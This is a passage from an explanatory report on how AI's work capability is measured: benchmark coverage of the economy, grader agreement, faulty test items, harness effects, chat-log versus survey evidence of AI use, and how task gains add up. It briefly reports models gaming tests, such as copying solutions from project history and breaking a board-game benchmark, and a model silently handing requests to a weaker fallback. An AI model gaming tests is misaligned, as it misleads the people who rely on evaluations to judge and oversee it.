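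The best evidence on messy work comes from inside the AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete real research tasks without help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If the typical tasks in the two rows take about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, a curve like METR's gives a 50% horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. Both are much shorter than the 12 hours METR gave Opus 4.6 in February, but the horizon doubled about every five months, fairly close to METR's pace. The estimate is crude because it uses only two points for each month, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in the result.

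Naam is more pessimistic because he looks at 80% success. He calculates a horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible requests, and about nine minutes at Google. Extending METR's benchmark trend to the same models would give horizons 33 and 41 times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend would predict.

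Part of this gap comes from whose speed is used to measure task length. METR uses the time skilled newcomers take, and Naam notes that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's researchers judge tasks by their own speed, a tenfold difference would shrink the gaps to about threefold and fourfold. The remaining gaps would be a reasonable estimate of the effect of messiness, but tenfold is an upper limit, so the actual effect may well be larger.

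At OpenAI, success depended more on the kind of work than on its length. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing code to serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports success rates of 69% for communication and 58% for analysis. By contrast, success fell by only 11 points between the two rows of October figures. Monitoring tasks may also be shorter than the others, but a range of 54 points is what one would expect if failures cluster by type of task.

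An employer could use figures like these to decide what to delegate, though even 79% is too low for work that nobody checks. TechRadar reports that assignments that look finished, like Astra's pilot experiment at Epoch, can contain mistakes that take people substantial work to correct.

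## Can the test results be trusted, and how much of the world's work do they cover?

Most kinds of work have no test of how well AI does them. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, compared 43 tests of AI agents, containing 72,342 tasks, with the work Americans do. They gave GPT-5 each task, or a sample of tasks from the larger tests, along with an outline of O\*NET's occupations and 41 work skills, and had it name every occupation and skill the task involved. Two people checked 90 of the results and agreed with GPT-5 about 90% of the time.

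Most of the testing effort had gone into computer and mathematical work, mainly programming. This field accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Other fields that people mostly do on computers got very little:

| Field | Share of its work that is digital | Share of test examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

The tests also focused on two skills, getting information and working with computers, and barely covered dealing with other people, which is part of almost every job.

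Wang and colleagues also report that the tests cover 56.5% of work domains (13 of 23 job families) and 85.4% of skills (35 of 41). A single example is enough for a domain or skill to count as covered, so these percentages don't show how well the tests measure each one.

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* uses a stricter rule. An AI judge matched the items in 29 tests to O\*NET's tasks, and a task counts as covered only if at least five items match it. By this rule the tests cover 924 of 18,797 tasks, or about 5%. Of 923 occupations, 208 have at least one covered task. Those 208 average between four and five covered tasks each, while a typical O\*NET occupation has about 20 tasks in total. Mercor estimates that 90% of American working hours go to tasks with little or no coverage. The tests cover lawyers' tasks well but hardly cover those of legal secretaries and court clerks.

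Mercor has a financial reason to report gaps in test coverage, because it sells tests that could fill them. Its chief executive wrote in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that it raised $750 million in November 2026, at a valuation of $20 billion, partly to expand that business. Mercor does say that its figures probably understate coverage, because it started from an incomplete list of tests, limited the number for each job family and left out tests that the best models have mastered. The true share of untested hours is therefore probably below 90%. Wang and colleagues, who have no such product to sell, found a similar imbalance. But Mercor borrowed their matching method, so a flaw in it would affect both maps.

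In another way, the five-item rule is lenient, because a model that gets four out of five items right could have a true success rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%. O\*NET's list of tasks is also incomplete. EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O\*NET Database* (2026) describes a Stanford working paper in which interviews with workers in just six occupations turned up 79 tasks that the database lacks.

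### Which tasks get tested

Low coverage needn't be a problem if the tasks are chosen at random. A poll of 1,000 randomly chosen people, for instance, can give a good idea of how a country will vote. But the people who build AI tests don't choose tasks at random, because they need ones that a model can do on a computer, with all the necessary information in a few files and a result that someone can grade. Scale AI explains that the Remote Labor Index, for example, left out projects that involved physical work, direct contact with the client or results that take a long time to judge, which left 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. Wang and colleagues conclude that methodological convenience has shaped the tests more than employment or economic value has.

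The features that make a task convenient to test also make it easier for AI. A model can't visit a building or overhear what a client is worried about, and developers can train it most easily on work that a program can check. So a high score on the tested tasks says little about the rest. If the tests cover a share $c$ of all work, and AI succeeds on a share $s$ of the tested work and $u$ of the untested work, its overall success rate is

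$$S=c\,s+(1-c)\,u.$$

Suppose that $c$ is 10% and $s$ is 80%:

| Success on untested work ($u$) | Success on all work ($S$) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 8% |
| 20% | 26% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 100% | 98% |

$S$ depends almost entirely on $u$, which nobody has measured. A new model that scores 90% on the tests instead of 80% raises $S$ by only one percentage point unless it also gets better at the untested work.

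Choosing convenient tasks probably makes AI look better than it is, but choosing difficult ones makes it look worse. Test builders drop tasks that every model can do, as Epoch did with its basic chart, because those tasks no longer separate good models from bad ones. The bias from convenient tasks is probably larger when estimating the share of all paid work that AI can do, because so much work involves other people or physical things, but the bias from difficult tasks could easily be larger within a heavily tested field such as programming.

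How long each task takes a person predicts $u$ fairly well for software, but not for the Remote Labor Index. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, models did no worse on projects that had taken professionals longer, and possibly slightly better. They could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

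### Human graders and AI graders

Even when a test includes the right work, the grades may be wrong. On one subset of GDPval, experts who judged the same deliverables agreed with each other only 71% of the time. To see what that implies, suppose that there are no ties, that one deliverable is always truly better, and that each expert picks it with probability $q$, independently of the others. Then

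$$q^2+(1-q)^2=0.71,$$

which gives a $q$ of about 82%. A majority vote of three such experts would be right about 92% of the time.

Random mistakes of this kind pull scores toward 50%. If a model's work were truly better in 90% of comparisons, single experts would prefer it in only about 76%, and if it were truly better in 10%, they would prefer it in about 24%. The best model's 74% on GDPval could therefore understate its lead. But some of the disagreement is surely a matter of taste, since two good lawyers can prefer different leases, and in those cases neither expert is mistaken.

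Experts are also slow and expensive, so many tests use an AI judge instead. The Center for AI Safety built one for the Remote Labor Index. The judge opens both the AI's and the professional's work in the proper software and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers adjusted it until it matched human graders on four earlier models, which had succeeded on 3.3% of projects overall. They then tried it on two newer models:

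| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

At most 35% of the GPT-5.5 projects that the judge accepted were real successes, even assuming it accepted every project that people accepted. A client who relied on the judge would pay for a lot of unusable work.

One of GPT-5.5's projects suggests why. The task was to produce a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied a good-looking picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was a crude, misshapen block. A judge can notice this only by opening the 3D file and looking around, which AI agents still do badly. Newer models' failures also look more like successes, so a judge tuned on last year's obvious failures will miss more of them.

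The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so it can help show which model is better, but not how many projects a model can finish. AI judges are probably more accurate on rubrics with simple factual requirements, such as whether the total on a restaurant check is $59.84, because they can verify those from the text.

### Faulty test items

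Sometimes the test itself is faulty. SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used programming test, takes its tasks from the history of real software projects. OpenAI examined the 731 public tasks in 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. AI agents and a researcher found faults in 200 of them (27.4%). Five experienced developers separately reviewed the same suspicious cases and found faults in 249 (34.1%).

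The faults can raise or lower scores. In one task, the instructions specified one space but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions failed. Other tests were so shallow that incomplete solutions passed. The best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% means passing about 587 tasks. If 200 tasks are faulty, only 531 are sound, so at least 56 of those passes came from faulty tasks. Some of these may have been good solutions to tasks with minor faults, but the score doesn't show how many.

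High error rates reported for tests need careful reading too. Stanford HAI reports that the share of invalid questions in nine popular tests ranged from 2% to 42%, with the highest figure for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But its chart's axis is labeled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that were faulty. If so, far fewer than 42% of all GSM8K questions are invalid.

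Even a few errors in a test's answer key matter once models approach full marks. Two researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder ran 12 models on 5,406 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that 63 of the official answers were wrong. That is about 1.2% of the questions, so a model that answered every question correctly would score 98.8%. If two models score 98% and 98.5%, the difference may come entirely from the answer key.

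Epoch AI began publishing reviews of other organizations' tests in October 2026, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI's own tests have problems too. GPT-6 Astra, for example, found a way to break the one that uses board games.

### One model, two scores

GPT-6 Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 came from the same model playing the same games with different harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the two harnesses differ in what the model can remember from one request to the next. The standard harness lets it carry forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The other also preserves its hidden reasoning and compresses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize ran both at several levels of reasoning effort:

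| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With its reasoning preserved, Astra solved nearly everything at every level of effort. This suggests that its main difficulty with the standard harness was keeping track of its conclusions rather than working out the rules.

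OpenAI based its claim about the arrival of AGI on the 99.9% score, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The headline goes too far, since the harness doesn't play the games. But 62.7% is the right score for ranking Astra against models that had only the standard harness. The 99.9% score is more useful to someone who wants to know what Astra can do with OpenAI's own features, and it also seems fairer to compare with people, who don't forget their reasoning after every move. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness.

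Smaller choices in how a test is run also affect scores. Epoch AI found that changing the harness moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15, as The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports. The choice of company that runs the model can change the score even more. GLM-4.6, whose weights anyone can download, scored about 80% on a science test through some providers and below 40% through others, partly because some answers were cut off and providers passed on settings incorrectly. A three-point lead therefore means very little if two laboratories each tested their own model in their own way.

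### Scores that are too high or too low for the model

A model can also do well on a test because its training data included the answers. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025) reviews about 100 studies of flaws in AI tests and lists contaminated data and deliberate gaming among the problems. According to Stanford HAI, critics accused Meta in 2025 of tuning special versions of its Llama 4 model for a public ranking and possibly training on test questions, and Meta disputed this.

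A model's score can be misleadingly high if it trained on the answers or found them during the test. On SWE-Bench Pro, some models copied the correct solution from the project's history. When Artificial Analysis replaced that test with another in its index of coding agents, GPT-5.5 rose from 65 points to 76, overtaking Claude Opus 4.8. Keeping the questions private helps against both problems, but it prevents outsiders from checking the questions for faults.

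A test can also underestimate a model by giving it poor tools, or too little time or money, for work it could otherwise do. For its newer results on the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent a computer with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Claude Fable 5, which costs more to run.

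These changes make the new scores better estimates of what AI can do, but harder to compare with the old ones. The best published score rose from 4.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 15.8% for Fable 5. Some of that rise comes from the better set-up, but nobody has published how much. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both had the new tools and the critic, so most of the gap between their scores, 8.3% and 15.8%, is probably due to the model.

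Safety measures can distort scores too. When a request looks dangerous, Fable 5 may pass it to a weaker model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that professional testers couldn't readily tell which model had answered. It also reports that the fallback rate on one test, ProgramBench, was 100%, which means that a score on that test under Fable 5's name doesn't measure Fable 5.

Budgets may also help explain how AI can settle a famous mathematical question and still score close to zero on a test of open problems. Adamczewski and Bloom note in *FrontierMath Erdős* that in July 2026 Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about polynomials, and said that Claude Fable 5 had been used to find it. They then tested five AI models on 68 problems that were still unsolved in August 2026, with a budget of $300 for each problem and no human help. GPT-6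 Astra solved two (3%), and the others solved none. Announcements of breakthroughs usually leave out the failed attempts, the cost and the amount of human guidance. They show what AI can achieve at its best, while the test measures how often it succeeds on a fixed, fairly small budget.

### What a trustworthy test would need

To support the claim that AI can draft leases, researchers have to test it on many leases, for different kinds of client and with different complications. If a model succeeds about 80% of the time, they need roughly 250 leases to estimate its success rate to within five percentage points, and about 60 to get within ten. Testing 60 examples of each of O\*NET's 18,797 tasks would require more than 1.1 million examples. If an expert took an hour to grade each one, the grading would take over 500 people a full year.

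An estimate for the whole economy could take much less work. Researchers could draw 400 tasks at random, in proportion to the hours that people spend on them, and test one typical example of each. That would give the average success rate to within about five points, though the sample would be too small to show much about any single occupation. Many of the 400 tasks would be hard to test, such as calming a patient or inspecting a roof. Researchers would have to arrange real trials of those or report them as untested. Replacing them with something easier to grade would again bias the results toward easily graded work.

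*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a study of how well AI tests measure what they are meant to, recommends representative data, statistical comparisons between models, preparation for contamination and analysis of models' errors. The grading results also suggest that several experts should grade each item without knowing who did the work, and report how often they disagree. If an AI judge replaces them, researchers should check it against people again for each new generation of models, because the judge for the Remote Labor Index was accurate on older models but wrong by a factor of two or three on newer ones. Researchers should also publish the harness and the budget, and ideally results at more than one budget.

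Finally, people should take the same test under similar conditions. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes how Mercor hired 12 junior accountants to do simplified versions of four tasks from its accounting test. They averaged about 37%, and most attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts, each in under ten minutes. Four well-defined tasks are far too few to show that AI can replace an accountant. But without the human scores, readers might have assumed that a model scoring 60% on those tasks was worse than junior accountants.

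## Which tasks do workers actually use AI for?

In one week in November 2025, people used Anthropic's Claude for more than 3,000 of O\*NET's tasks, over three times as many as Mercor found tests for. Usage records therefore cover more kinds of work than most tests do, but they don't measure how well AI does that work. To collect these records, researchers either sort AI companies' chat logs or ask workers what they use AI for, and the two methods produce very different results.

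### How Anthropic sorts conversations

The best-known project that uses logs is the Anthropic Economic Index. For its January report, *Economic primitives*, Anthropic (2026) took a random sample of one million conversations from its chat product, Claude.ai. It took another million exchanges from its API, which lets businesses build Claude into their own software. Claude does most of the sorting itself, which protects users' privacy:

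1. It assigns each conversation to an O\*NET task, such as modifying software to correct errors.
2. It labels how the user works with it. Handing over a task with little discussion ("directive") and handing it over but sending back corrections ("feedback loop") count as automation. Working on something together, asking for an explanation and asking for comments on one's own work count as augmentation.
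3. It answers a fixed set of questions. Was this for work, coursework or personal use? How long would a professional need without AI? How much freedom did Claude have to make decisions? Did it complete the task?
4. Anthropic adds up the answers and uses O\*NET to link the tasks to occupations.

"Automation" here describes a way of working, not the difficulty of the task. A request to translate a paragraph into French counts as automation, although it leaves Claude little to decide. Anthropic compared some of Claude's answers with human ratings on a small set of transcripts and considers the answers right in direction but not exact.

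Use is concentrated in a few tasks, mostly programming. In its March report, *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) found that the ten most common tasks made up 33% of API traffic and 19% of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026, down from 24% of conversations in November. Tasks from computer and mathematical occupations accounted for 35% of Claude.ai conversations. But for 49% of jobs, at least a quarter of the tasks had appeared in the logs by then.

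On Claude.ai, people collaborate with the AI (augmentation) slightly more often than they delegate tasks to it (automation). In November, 52% of conversations counted as augmentation and 45% as automation, and the share of augmentation had risen slightly by February. In the API, about three quarters of exchanges were automation in November, but that share had fallen sharply by February.

How much people delegate to AI depends on the product as well as the task. The newest report, published in June (Anthropic, 2026), compares ordinary chats with sessions in Claude Code, a tool that works on its own for long stretches. When the output was a blog post, the median chat had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt. A sample with more Claude Code sessions would therefore show more delegation even if people were doing the same work.

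More than 15% of ChatGPT messages in OpenAI's data are classified as editing written materials, a much smaller category for Claude. Stewart reports that Epoch AI has opened a public explorer of ChatGPT use, built on metadata from 8.3 million messages, and found that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled.

### Claude's estimates of success and time saved

According to Claude's own estimates for November, the average Claude.ai task would take a professional 3.1 hours alone and took about 15 minutes with AI. That looks like a twelvefold speed-up, but Claude judged only 67% of the conversations successful. The last column of the table assumes, like GDPval's formula, that the user redoes every failed task by hand:

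| Kind of request | Time alone | Time with AI | Success | Speed-up ignoring failures | Speed-up with failures redone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managing personal life | 1.8 hours | About 15 minutes | 78% | 7 times | 2.8 times |
| All Claude.ai conversations | 3.1 hours | 15 minutes | 67% | 12 times | 2.4 times |
| Developing software | 3.3 hours | About 15 minutes | 61% | 13 times | 2.1 times |

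Software has the largest gain if failures are ignored, but the smallest once the user redoes the failed work. The real gains could be even smaller, because Claude fails more often on long tasks, which take longer to redo. But Anthropic notes that the sample came mostly from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the models of late 2026 would probably succeed more often. The larger problem is that Claude graded its own work and saw only the conversation, so it couldn't know whether a program crashed later.

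Claude classified 49% of API exchanges as successful. But Anthropic can see only one API request and its reply at a time, so a job that succeeded on the third try may count as two failures and one success.

### Asking workers

Logs cover only people who use AI. To find out what share of workers use it for a given task, Bick, Blandin and colleagues surveyed nearly 14,000 American workers aged 18 to 64 for *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). They ran the survey in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. The researchers are economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, Vanderbilt and Harvard.

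Nobody would sit through a list of O\*NET's roughly 2,000 detailed work activities. So each worker typed in a job title, and the researchers showed them the ten most important activities for that occupation. The worker ticked those that were part of the job, 4.7 on average, and then those for which AI regularly helped. A task's adoption rate is

$$a_t=\frac{\text{workers who use AI for task } t}{\text{workers who do task } t}.$$

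The respondents came from an online panel that isn't a random sample of Americans, so Bick and colleagues weighted the answers to match the population by age, education, income, occupation and other characteristics. In earlier work, the survey also matched government figures on things it hadn't been adjusted for, such as working from home, which suggests the approach is sound. But some people use AI without realizing it, such as when a program suggests the end of a sentence, so the true rates are probably higher.

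By May 2026, 45% of workers used AI for their jobs, up from 33% in August 2024, according to Equitable Growth's study summary, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). *Humans in the Loop* (2026) estimated the share at about half in January.

Bick and colleagues call workers' use of AI "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations and for more than 40% of tasks, at least one worker in five uses AI. But adoption exceeds 50% in only about 40% of occupations and for fewer than 3% of tasks, and it doesn't reach 70% for any task.

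| Task | Workers who use AI for it |
|---|---|
| Reading documents to gather technical information | 61.3% |
| Preparing research reports | 60.7% |
| Analyzing data to find trends or relationships | 57.5% |
| Researching laws, precedents or other legal data | 50.1% |
| Checking documents for accuracy or compliance | 7.9% |
| Driving trucks or other vehicles to or at work sites | 0% |

The share of workers who use AI is much higher in some occupations than for any single task. Among information security analysts, 85.4% use AI, because different people use it for different parts of the job. If everyone in an occupation did five tasks and had an independent 30% chance of using AI for each, 83% would use it for at least one. But the same people tend to use AI for several tasks, so the share using it for each task would have to be above 30% for the total to reach 83%.

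The extreme rates are less certain than they look, because a task or occupation needed only 20 observations to be included. If 14% of workers used AI for some task, a sample of 20 would contain no users about 5% of the time. A tick also doesn't show how much help the worker got. Someone who has AI suggest a title for a report counts the same as someone who has it write the whole report.

### Why the logs and the survey disagree

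Bick and colleagues compared their results with logs from ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot, after grouping everything into 332 broader activities. The correlation between the survey and the logs was 0.34 for Claude, 0.11 for ChatGPT and 0.10 for Copilot. The logs hardly agreed with one another either, with correlations between 0.08 and 0.38. The table shows the most common activity in each source, as a share of all AI use in that source:

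| Activity | Survey | ChatGPT | Claude | Copilot | Workers whose occupation includes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing documents | 0.1% | 15.1% | 3.7% | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| Designing computer systems or applications | 2.0% | 0.5% | 16.7% | 0.1% | 11.5% |
| Gathering information from physical or electronic sources | 0.5% | 3.5% | 0.7% | 23.2% | 6.6% |
| Directing an organization's operations | 4.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 43.0% |

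Much of the disagreement comes from how the logs are sorted. Suppose a lawyer pastes in a clause from a lease and asks AI to make it clearer. O\*NET counts this as part of preparing legal documents, but a program that sorts conversations without data on the user's occupation may file it under editing. Nearly everybody edits at work, yet O\*NET lists editing as a separate activity only for occupations that employ 2.4% of workers. General labels like this one end up covering conversations from all kinds of jobs. A single activity accounts for 50% to 64% of the squared differences between the survey and each company's logs.

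Such sorting errors can distort occupation figures derived from the logs using O\*NET. If the lawyer's request is counted as editing, it adds to editors' apparent use of AI. Several studies of AI's effect on employment have relied on figures derived this way.

The logs also count conversations, while the survey counts people. Task $t$'s share of conversations is

$$c_t=\frac{\omega_t\,a_t\,n_t}{\sum_s \omega_s\,a_s\,n_s},$$

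where $\omega_t$ is how common the task is in the economy, $a_t$ its adoption rate, and $n_t$ the number of conversations each user has about it. Take an invented town where 400 people write reports and 50 write software. If 30% of the report writers use AI once a week and 60% of the programmers use it 20 times a week, the logs contain 120 conversations about reports and 600 about software. Software makes up 83% of the conversations but only a fifth of the users.

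Each company's logs also cover only its own customers. A programmer may prefer Claude, while an office worker may have Copilot because it comes with the employer's software. The ChatGPT and Claude data in the comparison exclude employers' accounts, and the Claude data are from early 2025, before the survey began asking about tasks. Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between users or periods.

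Grouping work into only nine broad categories raises the correlation between ChatGPT's and Claude's logs to 0.94, but the survey still correlates with each set of logs at just under 0.6. The top ten categories made up 19% of Claude.ai conversations in Anthropic's report, compared with 46% of Claude use in this comparison, because Anthropic counted thousands of narrow tasks.

The survey is better for estimating how many workers use AI for a task, since it includes workers who don't use it. But the survey also has a catch-all category, "direct organizational operations", which a manager who uses AI to write an email may well tick because writing emails isn't on the list. The logs are better for finding out what people ask AI to do, as long as researchers sort them by basic activities such as writing and coding instead of by occupation.

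The survey also doesn't count AI that no worker operates. Among customer service representatives, 30.1% use AI, about half what their exposure score predicts. Yet Anthropic finds plenty of automated customer support in its API traffic, including help with payments and bills. A chatbot that answers customers directly may take over part of a representative's work without the representative using it.

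### How well exposure scores predict use

Tasks with high exposure scores should also have high adoption rates. Bick and colleagues tested several sets of scores, including the three that Eloundou and colleagues built from GPT-4's labels:

| Score | Variation between occupations explained | Variation between tasks explained |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$, a language model alone | 5% | 7% |
| $\beta$, half credit for added software | 40% | 34% |
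| $\zeta$, full credit for added software | 50% | 44% |
| Felten, Raj and Seamans | 53% | No task scores |

The score that counts only what a language model can do alone barely predicts AI use, but the score that gives full credit for tasks requiring extra software predicts it fairly well. This is probably because today's chatbots already do much of what needed extra software in 2023.

Workers make little use of AI for some exposed tasks, such as checking documents for accuracy or compliance. The exposure score for that task predicts that 27.6% of workers would use AI for it, but only 7.9% do. Obtaining formal documentation or authorization shows the opposite pattern, with predicted use of 9.3% and actual use of 45.5%. Perhaps the raters pictured someone waiting at a counter, while the workers were thinking of the application they had to write.

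AI use for legal research is also higher than predicted, at 50.1% against 27.8%, but for a different reason. Several other tasks have the same prediction of 27.8%, which is apparently the highest the method gives to any task, however exposed. Lawyers' use of AI for research is unusually high even for a fully exposed task, so it isn't evidence that the raters scored legal research too low.

Exposure is a poor guide to whether a particular person uses AI. Occupation explains about 18% of the differences in AI use between workers, and exposure ($\zeta$) explains 8%. Exposure explains under 3% of the differences in whether a particular worker uses AI for a particular task.

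### Why people doing the same work differ

Most of the variation in AI use is between people who do the same task. The task explains 11% of the variation in whether a worker uses AI for it. Adding age, sex, race and education raises this to 13%, while adding a separate term for each person raises it to 44%. Some people use AI for much more of their work than others do. Part of this may be because some survey respondents tick more boxes than others, but that seems unlikely to account for a 33-point increase.

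The term for each person covers skill, access, trust and the employer's rules all at once. Bick and colleagues could test only one of these explanations directly, that people learn to use AI on one task and then apply it to others. Three results support it:

- Among workers who use AI, those who started at least six months earlier use it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users in the same occupation.
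- Workers whose other tasks are ones for which people commonly use AI are more likely to use it for the task in question. A 10-point rise in use on the other tasks goes with a rise of 5 to 7 points on this one.
- Workers whose tasks draw them into using AI at work are also more likely to use it at home.

The first result could just mean that enthusiasts started early. For the second, Bick and colleagues predicted each person's use from what other workers do, so the person's own enthusiasm matters less. But someone whose tasks suit AI may also have an employer who pays for it, in which case access to AI would produce the same pattern. The third result is the hardest to explain by employers' rules, because those rules don't apply at home.

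In Claude's logs, too, people who had signed up at least six months earlier had success rates about 5 percentage points higher than newer users. The gap was about 3 points when comparing users on the same narrow task. Practice may have made the earlier users better at using Claude, but people who got poor results may also have left before Anthropic took its sample.

Rules and liability probably limit AI use in medicine. Only 16.8% of medical secretaries use AI, against a predicted 61%, and adoption is also far below prediction for prescribing treatments and ordering tests. Bick and colleagues suggest privacy rules and fear of errors as reasons, but they didn't ask workers what their employers allowed or how much they trusted AI. The gap is even larger for receptionists, at 7.6% against a predicted 54.0%, and confidentiality seems a weaker explanation for them. Many may be too busy with the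 person in front of them to use AI.

Anthropic shows how much workers can use AI when their employer removes most of the obstacles. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents directed by employees worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. The company has rebuilt its work around AI, but it also hires people who are unusually keen on the technology and good at using it, so comparing it with other companies can't separate the effect of access from the effect of skill.

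Learning from experience is the best-supported explanation so far, but that may be partly because it was the easiest to test with this survey. An experiment could separate the causes better by giving some workers access to AI, others access and training, and others a clear rule that they may use it with confidential files.

### What use shows about ability

If many people keep using AI for a task, it presumably helps them, but that doesn't show its work is as good as a professional's. The clearest example is software, which people use Claude for most, even though Claude judged itself less successful at it than at managing people's personal lives. A programmer can test the code and try again, and a success may save hours, so using AI is worthwhile even at a modest success rate.

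People also choose tasks for convenience. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* describes Anthropic's study of 207,049 sessions in which researchers used Claude. Data analysis made up 33.7% of the sessions, compared with an estimated 27.6% of researchers' working time. But the scientists surveyed rated coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results. Similarly, managers were 23% of the Claude users in Anthropic's spring survey, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. Many of those managers were probably using Claude to write or code.

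Users also differ in how much they think AI can do. In the same survey of about 9,700 Claude users, people estimated what share of their tasks AI could do alone. Those with at least 15 years' experience gave estimates about 10 percentage points lower than those in their first year of work. Experienced workers may know better what the job requires, or may have harder tasks. People who delegated more to Claude gave higher estimates, but the survey can't show whether delegating taught them what AI can do or they delegated more because they already thought it was capable.

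Low use is even weaker evidence that AI can't do something. In the measure of observed use that Mouchel and colleagues took from economists at Anthropic, a task must appear in the logs at least 100 times before it counts, so a task with 99 conversations gets the same score as one that nobody has tried. The score also depends on how people work. Steele and Cruz explain that a task gets half credit if users always collaborate with Claude and full credit if they always delegate, so two tasks that Claude does equally well can have different scores. A lawyer who drafts leases with a specialist legal service may not appear in the data at all.

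## Why does ability at many tasks not add up to an automated job or economy?

If AI makes 60% of a lawyer's work ten times as fast, the lawyer gets only about 2.2 times as much done, because the other 40% takes as long as before. Economists have several models of how gains on single tasks combine, which differ mainly in how much one task can depend on another.

### Saving time on part of a job

Suppose AI makes a share $s$ of someone's working time $k$ times as fast. Total speed then rises by a factor of

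$$\frac{1}{(1-s)+s/k}.$$

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. With $s$ at 60% and $k$ at 10, the overall speedup is $1/0.46$, or about 2.2. Even if AI did its share instantly, the speedup would be only $1/0.4=2.5$. Once AI is fairly fast, making it faster hardly helps. Raising $k$ from 10 to 100 increases the lawyer's speedup from 2.2 to about 2.5, while extending AI to another 20% of the work, with $k$ still at 10, increases it to about 3.6.

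The formula needs the share of hours, but people often know only the share of cases. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), a paper on automated governance reviews, points out that a success rate on routine cases doesn't show whether the remaining cases take more work than average. Say a firm reviews 100 leases. AI takes the 80 routine ones, which need an hour each, and a lawyer keeps the 20 unusual ones, which need four hours each. AI then handles 80% of the leases but only half of the hours. With $k$ at 10, the firm works 1.8 times as fast, not the 3.6 times you would get by using 80% as the share of hours.

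### From tasks to GDP

Hulten's theorem is the usual shortcut for estimating gains across a whole economy. If one activity becomes slightly more productive, total productivity rises by that improvement multiplied by the activity's share of the economy. For example, if drafting leases costs 0.1% of GDP and becomes 30% cheaper, total productivity rises by 0.03%.

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, a paper that first circulated in 2024, used the theorem to estimate AI's effect over ten years. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI would affect by the average cost saving on them:

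$$4.6\%\times 14.4\%\approx 0.66\%.$$

Acemoglu started with the roughly 20% of work that the 2023 exposure scores counted as exposed. He assumed that AI would be worth its cost on 23% of that work, a figure from research on computer vision, which gave him 4.6%. Two studies of early AI assistants suggested a saving of about 27% on labor, and labor was just over half of the total cost, so he put the overall saving at 14.4%. He thought even 0.66% might be too high, because the early studies covered tasks that are easy to learn.

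Newer evidence raises at least two of these inputs. When Bouquet and Sheffi weighted tasks by how often people do them, exposed tasks came to 57% of labor. And GDPval's time formula, with the best model's success rate of 74%, implies that a professional saves about 46% of the time on its assignments. The 23% is also doubtful, since a firm may have to build a vision system for one purpose, while a single chatbot serves many. The table changes one input at a time, and the "half" in the third row is invented:

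| Inputs | Share of tasks affected | Average cost saving | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| 57% of work is exposed | 13.1% | 14.4% | 1.9% |
| AI is also worth its cost on half of that | 28.5% | 14.4% | 4.1% |
| AI also saves 46% of labor | 28.5% | 24.5% | 7.0% |

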